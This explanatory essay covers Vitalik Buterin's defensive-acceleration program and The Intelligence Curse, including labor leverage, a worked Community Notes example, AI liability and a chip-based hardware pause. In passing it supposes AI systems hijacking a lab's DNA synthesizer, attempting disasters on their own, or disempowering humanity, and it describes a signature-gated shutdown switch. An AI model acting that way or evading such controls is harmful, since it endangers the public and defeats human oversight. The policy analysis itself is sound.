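# Defensive and decentralizing technology as protection for citizens' autonomy

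## Why citizens' power depends on being needed

Defensive technologies make it easier to protect people than to attack, watch or coerce them. With encryption, for example, a phone can scramble a message using very little computation, while an eavesdropper without the key would need an impractical amount to read it. Decentralizing technologies spread control of a system among many parties, so that no single company or government can switch it off or seize it. Some technologists, most prominently Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, want to speed up the development of both as AI becomes more capable. They hope such tools can help keep ordinary people free even if AI comes to do most of the work that employers and governments now rely on them to do.

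The worry behind that hope is about labor leverage, the bargaining power people have over employers and governments because they can withhold work, taxes or military service. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and the social contract, argues that citizens can remove leaders who neglect them because those leaders cannot have an economy or an army without the people. Citizens usually don't have to make this threat aloud, because a government that depends on a skilled population has its own reasons to build schools and to leave people free to work and think as they please.

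This kind of leverage may be fairly new. The forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* traces it to industrialization, which brought workers together in cities where they could organize, while states widened their tax bases and came to depend on ordinary people's willingness to fight. The essay presents this as a hypothesis and concedes that scholars have no single accepted theory of which of these developments caused democracy.

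### Strikes, taxes and military service

A strike works by imposing a loss on the employer. When dockworkers walk out, ships wait, and after some days the employer may lose more than a raise would have cost. If machines can load the ships, the walkout costs the employer little, so the dockworkers have little bargaining power.

There are early, modest signs of how software can change a strike. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a study of digital technology and union busting, examines a dispute with graduate workers at Boston University. An email there led people to fear that generative AI would do strikers' work. The university denied any such plan, and the study found no evidence that it had carried one out. The ordinary course-management system was a more concrete example. It stored course materials, grades and attendance records on a server, and an administrator could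 quickly give someone else access. Strikers who kept those records on paper could have withheld most of them.

The same study cautions that most employers who could use AI to replace striking workers would probably have replaced them well before a walkout. Later evidence of workers' lost leverage would therefore be mainly jobs that no longer exist, and only rarely broken strikes.

Taxes give citizens power less directly. Few wage earners can refuse to pay, since employers in many countries deduct the tax before the money reaches them. But a government that relies on taxing wages needs people to earn them, and it loses revenue when they stop working, emigrate or move into the informal economy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that workers owe income and payroll taxes, whereas existing tax systems do not treat AI systems as taxable persons, so each replaced worker may reduce public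 revenue. A government could recover the money by taxing the companies that own the AI systems, but it would then depend on a small number of companies instead of millions of earners.

Military service is the oldest of the channels, and the forecast about it is the most speculative. Rulers who relied on mass armies needed many people to risk their lives, and those people asked for representation and a fair sharing of the burden in return. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned early that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers, and ranked this as a greater long-run risk than the imprecision of the autonomous weapons of its day. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues more cautiously that autonomous forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and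 organization. A ruler would therefore still need some people, but fewer than before, so fewer people would be in a position to stop the ruler by refusing.

One objection is that people also hold power in other ways. Pensioners can swing elections even though they cannot strike, and courts, parties and civic groups routinely restrain governments without strikes. The forum essay accepts this and discusses what makes such institutions strong. If they draw part of their strength from a population whose refusal to cooperate would be disruptive, they may work less well once it no longer would be. This argument concerns the long run, since institutions change slowly.

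### How far the loss had gone by late 2026

AI had spread widely among American businesses by late 2026, though most still reported not using it. The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. In November 2025, it widened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so older figures aren't comparable. On the wider question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Census results tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a consistent range of 17% to 20% for December to May. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how the Bureau then changed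 its wording again because of an executive order and began asking about "Super Intelligence". The first two results after that change were 24.2% and 25.0%.

Counting firms understates how many people work alongside AI, because large employers use it most. Willison calculates that an average of about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI over the six surveys to early October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Neither figure measures replacement, because a bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot and an insurer that replaces its claims department with AI both count as users.

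Payroll records give more direct evidence of who is still needed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, through June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They found no widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample grew about 6% from November 2022, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI grew about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% in the data to July 2025. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and base pay has hardly changed.

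Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 and found none, whether they compared the graduates with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Both results can be true, because a graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation widens the first gap without becoming unemployed. Together they suggest that some employers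 may need fewer beginners in certain desk jobs, but not that employers in general have stopped needing people. Employment is also only a rough measure of leverage, because someone can keep a job while their employer comes to need them less.

### Withholding, leaving and protection

Someone whose work nobody needs may still have other defenses, and a tool that strengthens one of them may do nothing for the rest.

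Labor leverage is an example of the power to withhold, which is the ability to refuse to provide something the other side needs. This power is only as strong as the loss that refusing causes, so it disappears when a substitute becomes cheap.

The power to leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" in 1970, is the ability to take oneself, one's money or one's data elsewhere. Threatening to leave works only against someone who wants the person to stay. For example, an engineer who can join a competitor gets a better offer from her employer only if it wants to keep her. Leaving can also be an escape, which is valuable even if nobody minds the departure, as long as there is somewhere tolerable to go.

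A person is protected from force when others cannot easily rob, watch, jail or hurt them. This protection depends on how much effort an attack takes and on barriers such as locks, laws and encrypted phones, not on the person's usefulness. Encryption, for example, works as well for someone who has never held a job as for an engineer.

The central dispute over defensive technology is whether protection can make up for people losing the power to withhold their work. For example, a miner in a town where one company owns the mine and most of the houses can refuse to dig or move to another town, and a court and a solid door can keep the company's guards out of his home. If the company then installs machines that dig better than he does, it loses nothing when he refuses to dig. He can still move, but mines elsewhere may have bought the same machines. The court and the door protect him as well as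 before, but they don't provide him with an income.

These powers support one another. Workers planning a strike need to talk without their employer listening, so private communication helps them withhold their labor. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* observes that a state monitoring its population used to need large numbers of informants, police officers and analysts, and could watch only as much as those people could process. AI can lift that limit, exposing citizens to closer surveillance and replacing some of the people who might have refused to carry it out.

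### Attack, defense and decentralization

The offense-defense balance describes the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, relative to the resources the defender uses. For example, the balance favors a bicycle owner if a cheap lock forces a thief to bring a power tool and work in plain view for several minutes. It favors the thief if a ballpoint pen can open the lock, and buying a second lock of the same model will not help much. The balance can also shift when the owner changes nothing, such as when power tools become small and quiet.

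Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002, in a paper on threats to human survival. It assumes that people have more influence over the order in which inventions arrive than over whether they arrive. A car maker follows the same rule when it perfects its brakes before building a faster engine. Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, similarly argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction.

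Decentralization means spreading control so that a system keeps working when any one participant fails, misbehaves or comes under pressure. With email, for example, anyone can run a server, and a customer who falls out with one provider can open an account with another and still write to everyone. On a messaging service owned by a single company, a banned user loses access to the whole network. Decentralization therefore mostly affects people's power to leave. It can also exist in a system's rules but not in practice, as when a few large companies handle much of the world's email even though anyone can run a server. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first owners to many people, does not necessarily bring decentralization either. Billions of people own smartphones, but two companies control the operating systems on nearly all of them.

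### Orwell, the cypherpunks and free software

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell argued that costly, complicated weapons such as tanks, battleships and bombers favor despotism, while cheap, simple ones such as muskets, longbows and hand grenades give common people a chance. He expected this rule to have exceptions. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which worked fairly well and which almost any country could make. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build atomic bombs, so he expected the new weapon to strip subject peoples of the power to revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on research that finds an older parallel, in which scarce bronze armed a small elite of charioteers and plentiful iron later armed massed infantry.

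Two details of Orwell's argument bear on AI. He wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He also thought that if the bomb had been as cheap and easy to build as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralized police state or thrown the world back into barbarism. His history doesn't distinguish between two ways muskets gave people power. Muskets were cheap, which helped arm the people, and an army needed a great many men to carry them, which made rulers depend on the people. A cheap weapon that needs no one to carry it could still arm the people, but it wouldn't make rulers depend on them.

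Later movements applied a similar instinct to computers. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced the GNU project in 1983 and began the free-software movement, which holds that users should be free to run, study, change and share the programs they depend on. A user who can change a program, or pay somebody else to, does not have to accept whatever its maker decides. The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists, formed around a mailing list in 1992. They did not expect governments or companies to grant people privacy out of goodwill, so they wrote and published encryption software that anyone could use. The two movements mainly strengthened different powers, free software the power to leave and cryptography the power of protection. Neither had to ask whether those powers would be enough on their own, because the people who used its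 tools could still withhold their work.

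## Defensive acceleration: the case made by Vitalik Buterin

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a program for speeding up the development of technologies that favor defense and spread power, without relying on a central authority. Vitalik Buterin proposed it in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress and freer markets. He adapted the name from "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. The program includes encryption, vaccines, air filters, solar panels and public debate.

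### The argument

Buterin shares much of the accelerationists' enthusiasm. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the losses from the world wars and the Great Leap Forward look small beside the gains, and he considers even a ten-year delay in useful technology very harmful. Unlike the accelerationists, he wants people to choose deliberately which technologies to speed up.

One way to handle a very dangerous technology is to let a single trusted party control it. Buterin ran polls on three social platforms, asking whether people would rather see such a technology monopolized or delayed by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever of three monopolists he named. People who answer his polls are probably more suspicious of central power than most, so the results are better evidence of what d/acc's audience thinks than of what the public thinks.

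In *d/acc*, a follow-up written a year later, Buterin (2025) argues that democratic and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. People who cannot protect themselves have good reason to accept a ruler who can, and that ruler may never give the power back. His examples of societies where defense is easy are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose inhabitants long lived beyond the control of nearby states. He contrasts both with feudal castles, which are also good at defense but protect a lord from his peasants as well as from other lords, so it matters who can afford the defense.

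Finally, Buterin wants protection that doesn't depend on good people, or good AIs, being in charge. An air filter cleans the air no matter who owns it, but a national camera network that catches murderers under one government may catch dissidents under the next. He therefore favors tools that are more useful for building and protecting than for destroying. Few tools pass this test perfectly, since criminals can also use encrypted phones, but the test gives a reason to prefer air filters to camera networks.

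### Four domains of defense

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four domains. Physical defense covers large things such as buildings and power supplies, and biological defense covers microbes. The other two domains are digital. Cyber defense deals with cases where reasonable people would easily agree on who the attacker is, such as when a thief empties someone's account. They often wouldn't agree in information defense, because some readers see a lie where others see an unwelcome truth. A tool for information defense therefore needs a fair way to decide what counts as an attack.

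To show how the domains fit together, Buterin imagines a new virus threatening a city in 2042. Wastewater monitoring helped people stop the previous two threats early. This time a prediction market, where people bet on future events, puts the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. An update lets pocket air testers detect the virus, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. Thousands of people share readings from their testers using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about the data behind it. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home when they test positive, and the outbreak ends in two months.

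Filters and ventilation prevent many infections before anyone makes a decision. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose clean air has already cut that number from 3 to 1.5. Masks and staying home then need to prevent only a little over a third of the remaining infections, so the city can manage without forcing everyone indoors. The story is still a hope rather than a forecast, because it depends on cheap and accurate testers, a vaccine that works quickly, and a public that trusts both.

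In the 2025 essay, Buterin added a distinction between tools that help people survive and tools that help them thrive. He found that many do both. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and keep the lights on when the grid fails. Cheap medical scanners could help doctors treat the after-effects of an infection and help engineers connect brains to computers. The domains also depend on one another. Medical researchers need data, for example, and many patients will share theirs only if privacy technology makes them confident that nobody will use it for another purpose.

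Because of this overlap, people will buy such tools even if they don't expect a disaster. But people also need money to thrive. Buterin says he wants people to have both freedom from interference and the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. The 2025 essay contains detailed ideas for paying open-source developers, but no plan for replacing the wages of people whose jobs disappear.

### What goes wrong when one part is missing

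Buterin argues for combining defense with decentralization by describing what happens when either is missing. Some people want technology to be decentralized and to develop quickly, but pay little attention to defense. He thinks their approach may prevent one group from ruling the world, but would leave many groups able to attack. This would create a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and staying in power permanently. The approach also does nothing about the possibility that AI systems disempower humanity as a whole.

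Others would accept central control for the sake of safety. An extreme version is Nick Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. During Covid, he says, governments funded research that may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Scientists have not established where the virus came from, so the delay over airborne spread is the stronger example.

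The remaining option is decentralized defense without acceleration, which means slowing technology down. Buterin thinks this would give up enormous benefits and reward whoever cheats. He concedes that restraint sometimes works, citing the success so far of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work forever.

Protective tools are often hard to sell, which is a practical problem for Buterin's program. A company that gives away its code and keeps no central point of control gives up many of the usual ways to charge customers. Buterin acknowledges that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. He therefore wants new ways to fund public goods, projects that help many people but lack an obvious business model.

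One of his proposals, deep funding, is a way to divide a funder's money among projects. People are bad at judging the absolute value of a project. In one study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Deep funding therefore asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two software libraries contributed more to a given program, and by how much. Each juror answers only a small random sample. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates the remaining answers, and the system gives the most weight to the models that best match the jurors. The jurors keep control of the values while AI makes most of the comparisons.

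### Community Notes, worked through

Community Notes is a system for adding context to misleading posts on X, formerly Twitter, and Buterin has often praised it as a tool for information defense. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful or not. X combines the ratings using a formula that favors notes with support from people who usually disagree. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp attach notes to whatever it disliked.

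The formula predicts the rating that each user will give each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = general mean + user term + note term + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean is how favorable ratings are overall. The user term is higher for people who rate generously. The last part captures taste by multiplying the user's viewpoint factor by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The note term captures the rest, which is how much people like the note beyond what their viewpoints would predict. X shows a note when this term reaches about 0.4, subject to further checks.

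The system starts with the ratings, without being told who is on the left or right, and adjusts all the terms until its predictions come close to what people chose. It also penalizes large values, more strictly for the note term than for the viewpoint factors. It therefore tends to attribute a note's popularity to shared politics when politics could explain it.

Suppose the general mean is 0.3, the user terms are all zero, and the raters form two camps with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. The table compares two notes and, for simplicity, leaves out the penalty.

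| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the +1 camp | 90, all helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful |
| Ratings from the −1 camp | 10, none helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful |
| Simple average | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Outcome | X does not show it | X shows it |

Note A wins a simple vote. But the formula can predict 1 for the +1 camp and 0 for the other only if Note A has a viewpoint factor of 0.5 and a note term of 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. More supporters from the +1 camp would not help Note A. Note B has a lower average but a much higher note term, because both camps like it equally.

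The same rule makes it easier to block a note than to publish one. If everyone in the −1 camp rated Note B unhelpful, its note term would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and it would disappear. A determined camp can therefore keep corrections off its own side's posts. In 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared publicly, although many were poor or attracted too few ratings.

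Notes that do appear clearly reduce engagement. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44% once the note appeared. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. In a 2024 study of the system's wider introduction, Chuai, Tian and colleagues found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts overall, and suggested that notes arrive too late. Both findings can be true, since notes can work well on the posts they reach and still do little about misinformation in general.

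Community Notes also fits d/acc only partly, because it decentralizes judgment while X keeps the power to act on it. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and check for interference. But X owns the site and could change the formula or switch the notes off.

### If powerful AI arrives within five years

AI safety researchers made the objection that Buterin found most compelling. Building better filters, vaccines and software may take decades, but superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years. In that case, society would also need to slow the dangerous technology, and his 2023 essay offered no specific way to do that.

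Buterin is wary of detailed rules. California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a highly capable model, V3, for about $6 million. Buterin concluded that a threshold based on training costs could quickly become outdated. He also considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

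Buterin's first proposal is liability, which means letting people sue whoever caused the damage, under a rule that can stay the same as the technology changes. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with an AI system and because holding them liable would encourage companies to build tools that reliably follow a person's intentions. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it. He describes this as a kind of tax on control. A company that keeps control of its product would have to use some of that control for the public's benefit, while someone who gives a model away has less control and would often be less liable.

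Buterin would also hold owners and operators liable when an AI system hijacks their equipment. If an AI system broke into a laboratory's DNA synthesizer and used it to make a virus, victims could sue the laboratory. Owners, including those who have nothing to do with AI, would then have a reason to improve their security before an attack.

This last idea is the most original and probably the harshest, since it would punish victims of a break-in. A court could soften it by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, but a small clinic might still struggle to meet a standard that a large hospital could meet easily. Liability of any kind also works poorly for the worst disasters. No company can pay for the collapse of a country, and a company that would go bankrupt at $10 billion in damages has little extra financial reason to avoid causing $100 billion. Buterin accepts that lawsuits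 wouldn't restrain militaries or others who are effectively above the law.

### The hardware soft pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He would use it only at a critical moment, for example if AI systems close to superintelligence began acting in ways that risked catastrophe. He argues that a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

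Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. Every week, the chip would check for digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The hardware would stop running if any signature were missing. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one company's data center running while shutting down another's. This is the main advantage over a legal order to stop, because governments could exempt their friends and their armed forces from such an order.

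Buterin would exempt consumer devices. He sees the nuisance of going online every week as an advantage, because it would make people resist extending the scheme to laptops. He also prefers equal limits to the strategy of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to gain a decisive lead and then pressure China into accepting restrictions.

A worldwide off switch seems to conflict with Buterin's aim of minimizing central points of control, though its design does prevent some abuses. The three bodies can stop the machines but cannot control what they do, and none can reserve the machines for itself. A dictator who took over one of the bodies could therefore cause a shutdown but not gain a monopoly on AI.

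Yet requiring all three signatures gives each body a veto. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on AI, one body could threaten to withhold its signature until it got what it wanted. Requiring only two of the three would remove that threat, but then two bodies would have to agree before a pause could begin. Although the scheme spreads out the decision to pause, setting it up would take considerable central power, because some authority would have to choose the signers, make manufacturers install the chips and inspect data centers, including military ones.

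A pause could concentrate power if some countries stayed outside it. Suppose the chips covered 95% of the world's AI computing power, while one government held 2% on machines without them. During a pause, only 5% would still be running, and that government would control two-fifths of it. Before a pause could be safe, governments would need to know roughly how much unregistered hardware existed.

The proposal is therefore consistent with decentralization only in the limited sense that no signer can use the switch to rule. Buterin calls liability and the pause stopgaps, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. The pause would give more time to build cyber, biological and information defenses. It is also a power to withhold, like a strike, but three institutions, rather than many citizens, would hold it.

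### From "Balance of Power" to Devcon 8

By late 2025, Buterin was writing more about concentrated power in general. His December 30, 2025 essay *Balance of Power* describes three forces that bring progress but become dangerous when unrestrained. CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* lists them as Big Government, Big Business and Big Mob. Large organizations used to be slow and hard to coordinate, and their know-how leaked to competitors. Software has weakened both limits, because a company can now sell a product to billions of people while keeping the code and the controls to itself.

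Buterin especially dislikes alliances between governments and technology entrepreneurs, which he regards as powerful factions that should balance each other. *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* quotes him as preferring the entrepreneurs of 2013, who talked about escaping from governments, to those of 2025, who worked closely with one.

One of Buterin's remedies is mandatory diffusion, in which governments force technology to spread. The European Union did something like this by requiring phones to use a common charging port. Bans on noncompete agreements have a similar effect, because employees can take their knowledge to another company. He also suggests taxing products more heavily the more proprietary they are. He accepts that a government would have to impose these rules, although he considers an unchecked government even more dangerous than a company.

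Another remedy is adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for connecting a new product to an existing one without the maker's permission. A small company might sell ink cartridges that fit a large company's printer, or an app that shows posts from a social network without the network's advertising. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* gives this idea the most prominence. Adversarial interoperability mainly strengthens people's power to leave, since a user could abandon the network's own app without losing touch with friends. The network would lose some advertising revenue, so it might also treat its remaining users better. But spreading technology can also give more people dangerous tools, which makes good defenses more necessary.

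In March 2026, Buterin began describing Ethereum as one of several "sanctuary technologies", meaning free, open-source tools that help people communicate, manage their money and work together under outside pressure. This is a more modest aim than balancing governments and companies against each other, because a sanctuary gives people a refuge from a powerful institution that turns on them without making that institution weaker.

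He has also spent his own money on the program. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he allocated $40 million to biological defense, cybersecurity and secure hardware. It adds that he would rather limit what AI models can do than who may use them. The $40 million could support many small open-source teams, but a single large AI data center costs billions of dollars. To change which technologies arrive first, d/acc will need far more money than one donor can provide.

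Buterin gave a keynote on November 3, 2026, at Devcon 8, the Ethereum developers' conference in Mumbai. According to Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*, he said that AI was invalidating assumptions engineers had long relied on, such as the belief that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws. He still expects defenders to win in the end if they change how they write software. Virani, in *Ethereum’s biggest gathering came to India for the first time*, describes how Indian visitors to the conference claimed a discount by using a zero-knowledge proof, one of Buterin's favorite tools, to show that they held a valid Aadhaar, India's national identity document. The organizers therefore never had to collect thousands of people's identity data.

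His views on slowing AI remained mixed. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports from the week of the conference that Buterin thought trying to slow AI was hopeless and warned against safety for only a few. But on November 8, he welcomed opposition to new data centers. According to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he argues that better algorithms will let today's data centers do in four years what larger ones could do in two, so the delay does little harm. The extra time would help people strengthen their defenses, and science would slow much less than AI because research has many other bottlenecks.

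These positions can fit together if he thinks a complete halt is unrealistic but a slower buildout is possible. The data-center dispute also gave him an example of a decentralized slowdown. American voters had just decided 41 local ballot measures in ten states, 28 of which proposed limits on construction. People who cannot threaten an effective strike may still be able to refuse a building permit, at least while AI companies need land and electricity near them. But if one town refuses, the company may build its data center in another.

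Later that month, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticized a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to keep available. The plan was for the most responsible companies to build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then use the lead to make it safer before releasing it. Buterin argued that this amounts in practice to the nationalist case for racing, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". He said he had only medium confidence in his view.

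EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) sets out his reasons. The plan works only if the leading company can make its AI safe and keep control under great pressure. If several companies adopt it, each may see the others' progress as a threat, and the attempt to avoid a reckless race may start one. However, spreading defensive tools does not by itself make a superintelligent system safe, so a company that needed a lead to solve a hard safety problem could still defend the plan. Buterin's disagreement with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is about much the same question.

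Buterin instead proposes spreading defensive AI widely, so that no organization gains a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behavior, among several jurisdictions. If one part were in Switzerland and another in Singapore, for example, no single government could seize the complete model. This would protect against theft or a takeover, but it would not determine who receives the money the model earns. Buterin complains that the major companies' plans for sharing their gains focus on their own countries and include no enforceable arrangements for the rest of the world.

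## The case for spreading AI so that people stay economically needed

Buterin's program leaves open how people would earn a living if AI took their jobs. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) center their argument on people's earning power. They claim that governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people when they can earn from AI instead. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-dependent states to neglect their citizens. A government that sells oil may gain more from a new well than from a new school. AI could give many more governments, and most large employers, a similar incentive.

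Nobody has to plan this outcome. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago says most managers would accept an offer to halve their wage bill and get faster, more reliable work.

### How AI would climb a company

Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. A large firm hires many beginners each year and promotes some of them as older staff leave. In their example, set in 2030, a new AI system does a junior analyst's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. The firm first saves money by hiring fewer beginners, without firing anyone. As the systems improve, it uses a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion to lay off staff. AI then takes over the work of middle and senior managers, until only the top executives remain. In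 the last and most speculative stage, the board replaces them too. Firms that keep their human workers lose business to competitors with lower costs.

The paper lists several things that could slow this down, including regulation, unions and skeptical managers, and predicts a different course for small businesses and manual work. The fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fits the first stage, though it could have other causes. The later stages matter more for the curse, because a firm that depends on its senior staff still has to bargain with them.

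Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, since many live decently without producing much. Drago replies that they worked and paid into the system for decades, and that American workers won better treatment for the retired through the unrest around the New Deal. This explains how people gained pensions better than why they keep them once they can no longer strike. But today's workers defend pensions because they expect to draw one, and a population that never worked would lack those allies.

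### Avert, diffuse, democratize

*The Intelligence Curse* proposes a three-part remedy, and the first part is to avert catastrophes without putting AI under a single authority. If somebody used AI to start a pandemic, a frightened public might accept emergency control over the technology, and governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. Drago and Laine expect strong pressure to centralize AI after a person uses it to cause a major disaster, or after an AI system attempts one by itself, but no change in policy after a small disruption that looks like a glitch.

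Their protective measures resemble d/acc and include ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems and AI that rewrites old, insecure software. They want governments to pay for these on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated Covid vaccines. Some measures need central oversight, such as a proposed requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check who their customers are, much as banks must under money-laundering rules. This is far narrower than watching everyone, because it affects only people who buy particular materials.

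The second part is to spread AI so that ordinary people and small firms can use it to produce things others want. The third is to democratize institutions, which means tying them more closely to the people they serve. Proposals include campaign finance reform, faster courts, and AI auditors that could check confidential records without revealing them. Governments should also prepare to share AI's profits, perhaps through a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and pays citizens directly.

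Drago and Laine think each part of their plan would fail without the others. If AI spreads faster than defenses improve, a disaster may bring about the central control they fear. If reformers strengthen institutions while AI replaces most workers, the reforms must restrain leaders who need the public less and less, perhaps before the reforms are complete. And if people stay productive for a while but institutions remain weak, citizens will have little protection when AI overtakes them. The plan is demanding because all three parts must progress within the same few years.

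The first part of the plan overlaps with d/acc, but the two programs have different aims. Buterin wants above all to keep people safe, while Drago and Laine also want to keep them useful. A fully automated vaccine factory would suit Buterin's program well but give nobody a reason to hire people. Software that helped one nurse care for more patients would suit Drago and Laine's program, even though it wouldn't defend anyone from an attack.

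Their approach is meant to keep people's work needed, so that they earn an income and have the power to withhold their labor. This may not last, because a tool that makes a nurse more productive preserves her bargaining power only while the hospital needs a nurse to use it.

### Augmenting and automating

AI augments workers when it makes their effort more valuable, and automates their work when it makes them unnecessary. The same product can do either. In Drago and Laine's example, a new AI system might let a firm's best analyst do the work of ten, or it might replace all the analysts.

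A tool that helps every user can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose new software doubles what each of an agency's 100 translators can translate in a day. If lower prices triple orders, the agency needs 150 translators, but if they raise orders by only half, it needs 75. Drago and Laine accept that the effect on jobs varies, though they expect tools that complement labor to raise wages more often than not.

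They also expect augmentation to favor exceptional talent and so widen inequality. They take comfort that governments would still have a reason to invest in people, to find the rare ones who remain valuable. This is weak protection for everyone else. A country that wants a few brilliant scientists can run entrance exams and a handful of excellent schools, and the students who fail the exams gain no bargaining power.

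Proponents of this approach would rather see companies build AI that does part of a job than agents that do all of it. For example, a system might find information or suggest a plan while a person sets the goal and handles exceptions. Small businesses could also adapt models to what they know about their own customers and trade.

At $20,000 a year, an AI system that can do a skilled job is cheap for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for most people to buy for themselves. Advocates of spreading AI therefore want it to be cheap, and they especially favor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the price fell to $200 a year, a laid-off accountant could afford to start her own practice. But so could every other accountant, and her former employer would save even more by not rehiring her. Cheap AI gives people more ways to earn a living, but it doesn't make any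 particular worker harder to replace.

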